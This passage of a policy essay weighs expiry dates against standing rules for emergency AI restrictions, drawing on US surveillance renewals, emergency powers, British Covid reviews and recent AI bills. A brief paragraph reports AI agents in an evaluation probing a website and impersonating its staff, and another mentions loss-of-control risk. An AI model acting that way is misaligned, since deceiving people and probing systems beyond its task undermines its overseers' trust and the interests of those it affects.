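The later renewals were closer to routine. In 2010 the House voted 315 to 97 to extend the two remaining sections, and a related power from 2004, by one year. In May 2011 Congress extended all three unchanged for four more years, by 250 to 153 in the House and 72 to 23 in the Senate. During this time the National Security Agency was using one of the sections, Section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public and many of the legislators who voted did not know this.

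Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. When the sections came up again in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then ended the bulk collection through the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the sunset clause with opening that debate. The clause deserves some credit, since reformers needed a bill that Congress could not ignore. But it had achieved little in 2011, when legislators lacked the facts. Ackerman's opposition-led committees are meant to address this problem. The three powers lapsed in March 2020, when only the House had passed a renewal. The Senate passed a different version in May, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

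Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a longer record. It allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The collection also takes in messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI could search these without a warrant. According to Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, every renewal since 2008 set a new end date, and most changes to the law came through renewals. Leaving out short extensions, the main votes were:

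| Year | House | Senate | Length of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Five years |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Six years |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Two years |
| June 2026 | 198–218 | 47–52 | None |

Congress probably did not treat renewal of the surveillance law as a formality, since support fell from its 2012 level and the 2024 renewal was hard fought. An amendment that would have required a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie (Roll Call, *House approves surveillance authority reauthorization bill*, 2024). Congress made 56 other changes that year, but when the law came up for renewal again, supporters and critics could not agree on what those changes had achieved (CyberScoop, *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026).

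The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Republican defections defeated proposed renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress moved the deadline to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, as Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reports. The bill contained modest reforms, including prison terms for deliberate misuse. The Senate would not accept it because hardliners in the House had attached a ban on a government digital currency, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress then moved the deadline again, to 12 June.

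At the start of June, a three-year extension seemed to have bipartisan support. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the power while he was in line for the post. On 5 June the Senate voted against taking up a long renewal (Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026)). On 11 June the House rejected even a short one, with 19 Republicans joining most Democrats (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). The law expired the next day, within hours of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

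A legislature can fairly consider who will hold a power before granting it, though a purist might object that Congress was now fighting about an appointment instead of reviewing surveillance. Congress had also debated surveillance itself, and the demand for a warrant had already divided both parties for weeks.

The lapse also did less damage than many had warned. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had said the programme would go dark on 12 June. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the legal protection for companies that comply with them, stay in force until the orders run out. A court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center, a law institute that wants stronger privacy rules, accused supporters of using the threat of a shutdown to get a renewal without reform.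 Because collection was secure until 17 March 2027, legislators could hold out, as the model of renewal politics would predict.

An emergency AI rule could similarly let orders issued under it, such as a halt on one dangerous model, stay in force for a few months after it expires. Legislators would then have less to fear from a failed renewal and less pressure to approve a bad text at the last minute. But a government that expected to lose the renewal vote could issue a batch of long orders the day before the deadline, so the rule would need to cap how long any order could outlast it.

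### Presidential renewals and British reviews

Emergencies declared under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 also expire unless renewed, but the president can renew them. A national emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president notifies Congress, in the preceding 90 days, that it will continue. Presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, which has now lasted more than 45 years. The act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for four decades neither chamber voted on the question.

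Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such resolutions need the president's signature, so Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber to overrule a president who disagrees. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override the veto, 248 to 181, fell short of two thirds. In one poll cited by Weitzman (2021), 55 per cent disapproved of the emergency declaration and 37 per cent approved.

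The emergency continued even though majorities in both chambers had voted to end it. The president could keep an AI rule built this way in force past each yearly deadline for as long as a third of one chamber agreed.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a better test of review by a legislature. It passed the House of Commons in one day in March 2020, without a recorded vote, and most of its powers were to end after two years. Under pressure from members of parliament (MPs), the government added a vote in the Commons every six months. If the Commons voted against keeping the temporary powers, ministers had 21 days to end them.

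MPs approved the first renewal by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, after a debate of about 90 minutes, the second by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and the third without a recorded vote that October. Prosecutors had reviewed the charges brought under the act's power to detain possibly infectious people and found that all of them were wrong. MPs had that information and still renewed the power twice, which makes the renewals look worse than routine. Ministers dropped the power in late 2021.

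This is partly because MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a package, which also included sick pay and remote court hearings. The lockdowns that angered the act's critics were mostly imposed under a 1984 public health law, so a no vote would not have ended them. Swiss voters had a similar problem with the Covid-19 Act.

The first review did produce one concession. Dozens of Conservative MPs backed an amendment that would have required a vote before any new national restrictions. The Speaker did not allow a vote on it, but the health secretary promised such votes wherever possible, and in November 2020 the Commons voted on the second English lockdown before it began. The two-year limit, which was awkward to extend, ended more powers than the three review votes, which the government was sure to win. Most of the remaining powers lapsed in March 2022, and ministers extended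 only a few, for up to six months.

### AI bills with an end date

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to put them through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would apparently end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, using evidence from the programme.

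This applies Gersen's staged decision to AI, but with long stages. Developers release new models every few months, so one company might release twenty under the programme before Congress had to reconsider it. The recommendation after 360 days would come at a better time, but Congress could ignore it and the programme would continue.

Other proposals have been to suspend AI regulation for a limited time. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies and that Congress needed time to write a national standard. Two senators proposed shortening the ban to five years, but their compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In September Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the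 Senate, proposed letting companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that stood in the way of an AI product, and renew them for up to ten years in all.

Under these bills, by contrast, states could regulate AI again once the ban on state laws expired, so AI companies would be the ones asking Congress for a renewal. They might well get it. Cruz compared the ban with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access for three years. Congress extended that act repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

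### Representatives or voters

A legislature can renew a rule much faster than the public can. On 30 April 2026 both chambers of Congress approved an extension of a surveillance law within hours of the deadline, while the first two Swiss votes on the Covid-19 Act took place more than eight months after parliament acted. If researchers found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, legislators could lower a threshold the same week. But they can postpone a rule's expiry just as quickly. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill". Under the model statute, a legislature that wanted more time would still have to put the extension to a popular vote.

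Representatives can also amend a law. Voters could never have made the 56 changes of 2024, or traded a warrant requirement against a longer term. But the freedom to amend also lets representatives attach a ban on digital currency to a surveillance law. In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Legislators voting on such a package are hardly reviewing the power inside it. A country could require a separate vote on each emergency AI rule, as the model statute does.

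Lobbying is a bigger problem for renewal by the legislature than for renewal by popular vote. Under Ackerman's timetable, AI developers would have six chances in the first year to end a training halt, and each time they would need to win over only a few members, largely in private. In a popular vote they would have to persuade millions of people in public, although they could spend heavily on the campaign. Kysar's doubts about sunset clauses are strongest on this point. Still, legislators can question a lobbyist under oath and compare the answers with classified test results, which voters cannot do.

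Opponents of legislative renewal who question its public legitimacy have a good example in the lapse of 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress was expected to be friendlier to reform, but leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new members arrived (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Privacy advocates said this ignored the election. They had some reason to complain, but few people can have chosen a candidate because of one surveillance law, so the election is weak evidence of what the public wanted. A separate vote on an AI rule would at least show directly whether voters supported it.

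A country could use both methods. The legislature would have to renew the rule every two months by a simple majority, with opposition-led committees reading the secret evidence, and the public would vote only if the rule was to last longer than a year. Legislators could then correct mistakes early, and voters would have a record of debates and reports to judge the rule by. However, this adds about five votes in the legislature before the public decides, and a rule that most voters would have kept could fail at any of them.

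## The case for AI rules that do not expire

An expiry date suits a danger that passes, and Ackerman assumed that the danger after a terrorist attack would pass. Supporters of permanent AI rules expect the danger from frontier AI to grow as developers train more capable models. If they are right, a restriction that makes sense when it is adopted will be needed even more when it is due to expire.

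Many of the abilities that make a model useful, such as finding flaws in software, also help attackers, and each new generation of models has more of these abilities. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

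More capable AI is not always more dangerous, because safeguards can improve too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that AI may be one of the best defences against careless or malicious AI. But in September he had called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On this view, a rule should last as long as safeguards lag behind abilities. Nobody knows how long that will be, so any end date written into the law today is a guess. A legislature can avoid guessing by keeping the rule in force until it is repealed or a stated condition is met.

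### The laws already in place

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers above the revenue threshold face fines of up to $1 million per breach. The act gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

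The frontier rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) have no expiry date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions, including that of a frontier model. Two other offices must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The legislature can ignore all of this, and nobody has to report on whether California still needs the law. The act gives way to any federal law that overrides it, so Congress could end it without California's consent.

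New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now much like California's law. Its penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The official online text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives a starting date but no repeal date. The Act requires a broader review than California's law does. From 2028, the state's financial regulator must report every year on incidents and model safety and recommend any changes to the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

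Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could give legislators good evidence about the companies, but evidence that a developer has followed every rule would not show that the rules are worth keeping.

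The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The act has no expiry date either, but the Commission must evaluate it by August 2029 and every four years after that, and must review some parts earlier and more often. The Commission can also adjust some technical details, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". This power lasts five years but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. By contrast, a Swiss urgent act without a constitutional basis ends if nobody acts.

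The EU has postponed its main duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as toys, it has moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponed duties still have no end date.

None of the three American state laws resembles a training halt. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes all three as transparency laws and argues that more capable models now require binding rules that go beyond disclosure.

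### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei set out such rules on 30 November 2026. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei's outline has five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. An agency could also hold back models that reached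 certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Only the waiting period has a length in days. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let an agency increase it substantially. The period limits what a company may do with one model, and the law would impose a new wait on the next. Unlike the Swiss end date, it would not determine when the law itself ends.

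| Proposal | What ends the restriction on a particular model |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment and outside testing | The company completes them |
| Power to block a release or training run | The government lifts the block |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency extends the wait |
| Capability thresholds | The company shows matching gains in safety and security |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing; their access continues |

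Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March 2027. If the required wait is 60 days, the company may use the model for research on more capable successors from 30 April. If it is 90 days, the company may do so from 30 May. The wait ends without approval from a legislature or electorate. If the company finishes another such model in September, a new wait begins.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer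 one, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. A rule that needed a new majority every year would have trouble lasting that long.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait as a voluntary experiment. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A company can also drop an experiment whenever it likes, which is one reason to put the wait in a statute.

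The power to block models would matter more than the wait, but it is also easier to abuse. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process so that it cannot make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would answer some of the complaints about Lutnick's letter. Lifland also supports the power but doubts any process can prevent disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Letting an agency extend the wait raises a similar problem, because enough extensions would amount to a ban. A legislature could make the power permanent and still limit how long each order lasts.

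### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

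If compliance cost, say, $20 million a year whatever a company's size, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while a rival with revenue of $500 million would spend 4 per cent. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

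Amodei does not seem to have answered Sacks directly, but his proposals contain part of a reply. Rules that cover only companies at or near the frontier would exempt most of the small custom models Sacks worries about. California already spares smaller firms its heaviest duties. A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but it does not need a safety framework. Sacks's charge is stronger for a company that is catching up with the leaders and has just come under the rules.

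Exempting small firms to avoid favouring large ones may leave some of the danger unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The California legislature said in SB 53 that such models may one day need further laws.

Amodei's position on state law also fits poorly with the charge. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that compliance should not protect a company from liability, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a leading developer's blueprint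 of June 2026 that would write the three state laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating. Sacks's suspicion fits that plan better. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but complains that they are too weak, which would be an odd objection to a scheme that existed only to protect Anthropic.

Regulatory capture would still do more harm in a permanent law than in a temporary one. If the largest developers obtained a permanent rule that kept rivals out, they would benefit until a majority repealed it. If the rule had an end date, they would have to defend it in public at least once to keep it. But they could also use an end date to get rid of a rule that restrained them.

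### Rules that end on a condition

A law can also end when a specified event happens instead of on a set date. In a small example, SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, and the group dissolves once it has delivered its report. Anyone can check whether the report has arrived, but the conditions people propose for ending AI restrictions are much harder to check.

The best-known proposal for AI rules with no expiry date is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's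 *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The prohibition on superintelligence would reverse the Swiss default. An urgent act without a constitutional basis lapses after a year unless the public consents to it, whereas the prohibition would remain in force unless the public consented to end it. Ending it would also require scientific consensus, a condition with no Swiss counterpart, so a divided scientific community would keep the prohibition in place even if nearly everyone wanted superintelligence.

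The statement does not say how much support counts as strong. Suppose a country required 60 per cent of voters to favour lifting the prohibition, and compare that with a rule that lapses after a year unless a majority approves it:

| Situation | Rule that lapses without approval | Prohibition with two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 per cent want the restriction | Continues | Continues |
| 45 per cent want it, 55 per cent want it lifted | Lapses | Continues |
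| Nobody holds a vote | Lapses | Continues |
| 70 per cent want it lifted, scientists disagree about safety | Lapses | Continues |
| 70 per cent want it lifted, scientists agree that it is safe | Lapses | Ends |

The two designs give the same result when a clear majority wants the restriction. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports a poll in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. If that support held up in a real campaign, the prohibition would survive a Swiss vote too. But the statement's organisers commissioned the poll, and respondents had not heard months of argument about lost jobs, medicines or competition with China. The choice of default matters if support falls below half, or if the authorities never hold a vote. Which default is better then depends on whether lifting a needed restriction would do more harm than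 keeping an unnecessary one.

A legislature would have to turn the two conditions into a procedure. It might, for instance, ask the national academies of science to appoint 30 experts and require 24 of them to declare the technology safe before voters decided. Whoever chose the experts would strongly influence the result. A panel full of industry scientists might agree too soon, while one full of committed opponents might never agree, leaving the country with a permanent ban when its voters had accepted a conditional one. The scientists might also fail to reach a consensus about systems that nobody was allowed to build, though research on safety and on weaker models could continue.

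OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a more gradual version, with shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Their plan gives no role to government, as Parekh observes, so the companies would apparently judge the proof themselves. Anthropic's present pause on the general release of new frontier models has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides when its filters against misuse have improved enough to end the pause. Amodei's capability thresholds also end on proof of safety, but he would have a government agency examine that proof.

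### Do permanent rules outlive their reasons?

Opponents of permanent emergency rules can cite many examples from history. The American emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979, and the Swiss government kept many of its wartime powers after 1945. Officials seldom try to give up powers they hold. Posner and Vermeule can answer that governments have also lifted many wartime restrictions without a deadline requiring it, so a permanent rule need not last for ever.

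The objection is weaker for reporting duties than for a training halt. If California's incident reports became pointless, companies would waste some staff time, whereas a needless halt could keep a useful medicine or a new competitor off the market for years. Permanent rules with a fixed threshold can also become stricter without a decision by the legislature. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, including some that make ordinary products. Better methods also let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computing power, so the same rule can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change.

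Defenders of permanent rules reply that a legislature can repeal or amend any law that has stopped making sense. New York did so unusually quickly. By April 2026 it had repealed the original RAISE Act and replaced it with a new version, months before either could take effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The EU's postponements also show that permanent AI laws can be changed.

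But both legislatures were loosening rules that had not yet begun to apply, and large companies had good reason to want the changes. These cases are weak evidence that legislatures would repeal a rule that has been in force for years and that the same companies now favour because it burdens their rivals more. Small developers and the general public would have to organise the repeal, and they are much less able to do so.

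Built-in reviews are meant to help with this, but they are easy to ignore if they have no consequences. For four decades, Congress neglected the reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires every six months, and the yearly reports in California and New York could be neglected too.

Under a stronger form of review, an independent reviewer would examine a training halt every year and publish a finding on whether the danger still justified it. If the reviewer found that it did, the halt would continue without a vote. Otherwise, the halt would end after 90 days unless the legislature voted to keep it. Supporters would not need to win a new majority every year while the danger lasted, and opponents would not need one to end the halt once the danger had passed. The main political fight would then be over who is appointed as reviewer, and AI developers would have strong reasons to join it.

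## What a one-year deadline does when harm may be permanent

A permanent rule that stays in force after the danger has passed costs money and delays useful products until somebody repeals it. If a temporary rule lapses while the danger remains, the harm is harder to estimate, because it depends on what happens while there is no rule and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards.

### Harm that a later law can repair

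Swiss votes on urgent measures have mostly concerned credit, construction, prices, asylum and health. On most of these subjects, a mistaken no vote would have cost a lot of money but could have been corrected later. When voters rejected cuts to unemployment insurance in 1997, the federal government lost the savings, but parliament could look for the money again later.

Replacing a rejected emergency law takes time. If voters had rejected the Covid-19 Act in June 2021, its financial aid would have ended on 25 September, and according to the Bundesrat, no replacement could have taken effect the next day. Parliament would have had to pass an ordinary law, which can't take effect until the referendum period ends. Some businesses might have gone bankrupt in the gap, though parliament could have compensated their owners later. The main limits on shops and gatherings would have stayed in force under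 the older, permanent Epidemics Act, a much milder outcome than having no law at all.

Some mistakes about AI are just as repairable. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, then regained it. A needless training halt would cost developers a year's revenue from better products, but it would not destroy the research behind them. If a duty to report incidents lapsed by mistake, regulators would miss some reports but could resume collecting them under a new law. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who dies before a new medicine arrives, so a restriction is not automatically safe.

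### Harm that may be permanent

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access as one distinctive feature of models that anyone can download. Suppose a ban on publishing the most capable models lapses on 1 March 2028 and a developer publishes one the next day. A law passed in 2030 could forbid further releases but could not recover the copies already downloaded.

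It is less clear how much harm this would do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues think regulators should ask how much risk an open model adds to what closed models and the internet already pose, but they found too little research to answer for most kinds of misuse. Abilities also spread to open models without a lapse. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model in June 2025, scored 147.5. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot let anyone download in January 2026, scored 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. A lapse might therefore only make abilities public some months before another developer would have published them. Those months can still help people prepare defences, and the delay may have grown, since Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, reports that the gap between open and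 closed models reopened in 2025.

A model might also help somebody kill many people. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One of its examples is a model that gives expert help in making a biological or chemical weapon. A law passed after such an attack could prevent another but could not undo the first. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that restrictions on models are the best protection against misuse. They would rely mainly on defences elsewhere, such as email filters against phishing. If those defences are good, letting temporary rules on models lapse does less damage.

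People disagree most about whether humans could lose control of an AI system for good. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) includes an irreversible loss of control among the risks of advanced AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI improve its own successors without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to align it with human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Davidson (2026) takes the danger more seriously but says in *Updates from METR report* that a runaway acceleration is "far from inevitable" because shortages of computing power could slow it.

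Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which AI agents, during an outside company's evaluation, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data. In November Epoch tested six leading models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Systems that disregard their instructions but cannot yet replace an office worker cause problems that people can fix, but this is weak reassurance for a rule meant to cover the models of the next three years.

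### Comparing a deadline with a standing rule

A small calculation shows how much the size of the harm matters by comparing a rule that ends after a year unless voters approve it with a standing rule that continues until the legislature repeals it. Both are in force during the first year, so only later years affect the comparison.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the rule (*c*) | 10 units | Illustrative |
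| Chance that the danger is real, so that the rule is needed (*g*) | 50 per cent | Illustrative |
| Chance that voters end a needed rule (*v*) | 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent | Swiss voting record |
| Chance that a needless rule survives the deadline (*w*) | 10 in 21, or 48 per cent | Partly illustrative |
| Chance that a legislature keeps a needless standing rule (*k*) | 80 per cent | Illustrative |

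The figure of 10 in 21 assumes that the government drops half of needless rules before the vote and that voters approve 20 in 21 of the rest. Nobody knows which of the 21 Swiss measures were needed, so the calculation assumes that voters are equally likely to reject needed and needless ones.

Let *h* be the harm that a needed rule prevents in an average year, which is the yearly chance of the harm multiplied by its size. Ending a needed rule then loses *h* − *c* a year, and keeping a needless one loses *c*. The expected yearly losses, compared with always making the right choice, are:

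> Deadline: *g* × *v* × (*h* − *c*) + (1 − *g*) × *w* × *c*
>
> Standing rule: (1 − *g*) × *k* × *c*

| | Moderate, repairable harm | Severe, permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the harm, if the danger is real | 20 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Size of the harm | 100 units | 10,000 units |
| Harm prevented in an average year (*h*) | 20 units | 200 units |
| Expected yearly loss with a deadline | 2.6 units | 6.9 units |
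| Expected yearly loss with a standing rule | 4.0 units | 4.0 units |

The deadline gives better results when harm is moderate, because it removes many needless rules and does little damage when voters occasionally reject a rule that was needed. It gives worse results when harm is severe, because those mistaken rejections, though just as rare, now account for 4.5 of the 6.9 units of loss.

The two designs do equally well when

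> *h* = *c* × [1 + (1 − *g*)(*k* − *w*) / (*g* × *v*)]

With these inputs, the break-even point is 78 units, or 7.8 times the yearly cost of the rule. Above that level, the standing rule is better than the deadline. If legislators were 80 per cent sure of the danger instead of 50, the break-even point would fall to 27 units.

The Swiss record is too short to show whether the deadline is better in the severe case. With the other inputs unchanged, it would be better only if voters ended fewer than about 1.7 per cent of needed rules. One defeat in 21 votes is consistent with a true rejection rate from about 0.1 to 24 per cent, even assuming every measure had the same chance of rejection. Swiss voters were also judging credit controls and pandemic aid, not AI.

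The deadline's advantage in the moderate case depends entirely on the assumption that governments abandon half of their needless rules. If governments campaigned for all of them and voters approved 20 out of 21, 95 per cent of needless rules would survive. The deadline would then do worse than the standing rule in both columns. A vote helps only if voters reject bad rules more often than good ones, or if the need to win a vote persuades governments to drop bad rules.

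The calculation is also biased against the deadline, because it assumes that legislatures never repeal a standing rule that is still needed. AI developers will certainly lobby for such repeals. If a legislature ended needed rules as often as voters did, both options would carry the large losses, and the deadline would be the better choice however severe the harm. Supporters of a standing rule for severe dangers therefore have to believe that a legislature would resist that pressure better than voters would.

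### When the urgent law loosens safeguards

An urgent law can also loosen restrictions, though the discussion so far has assumed that it imposes them. The Swiss solar act of 2022 eased planning duties that protected nature and landscape. If voters had rejected it, according to Sahlfeld, it would have lapsed on 30 September 2023, and the protection would have returned.

After a wave of cyberattacks, a legislature might urgently let hospitals and power companies use a strong AI model that has not passed the usual outside tests. If voters wrongly ended that exemption, they would deprive these organisations of a useful defence until parliament restored it, whereas leaving a dangerous exemption in place may do permanent harm. A short deadline is therefore the cautious choice, and people who want a permanent halt to AI training could, without contradiction, want every exemption from testing to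 expire.

In the severe case above, suppose an exemption saves 10 units a year but causes 200 units of expected harm a year if the danger is real, and that governments and legislatures keep harmful exemptions as often as they keep needless restrictions. A standing exemption then has an expected loss of 76 units a year, and one with a deadline about 45. The exemption does net harm in expectation either way, and the first year's losses come before any vote, so a legislature that thought the danger this likely should not pass it at all.

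When an urgent law lapses, the legal protections it removed return, but its effects may remain. If the law had allowed developers to publish untested weights, the weights would still be public after voters rejected it. The model statute forbids emergency rules that order anything irreversible, and it should also forbid those that permit irreversible actions.

Some urgent laws would add one safeguard and remove another, for example by halting large training runs while shielding developers from lawsuits over past accidents. Rejecting such a law would end the halt and restore the right to sue, and voters could not decide on the two separately. This is one reason to keep each urgent law to one subject.

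### What changes in nine months

Under the model statute, people vote between eight and ten months after the legislature acts. Suppose a legislature had passed a rule on 10 June 2025, the day OpenAI released o3-pro, and voters had decided on it nine months later. Over those nine months, six new models in turn set a record on Epoch AI's index, raising the top score from 147.5 to 158.6. By 9 June 2026, the day before an unapproved rule would have lapsed, two more models had set records, and the top score was 162.5.

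The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training have improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the top score rises about 10 points in nine months, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and o3. Globaia put the record at 174 in November 2026, but Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so the figure is not strictly comparable with June's.

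Other measures suggest faster change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half of the time, based on how long a skilled person takes. A forum post on its early 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in the older estimate. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year or roughly sevenfold in nine months, according to Epoch's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). An ability that only large companies could afford to use widely when the legislature acted might be cheap by the time of the vote.

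A third measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used data on 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it did in more than five years at the old one.

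If these rates continued, the following would change between the adoption of a rule and the vote on it:

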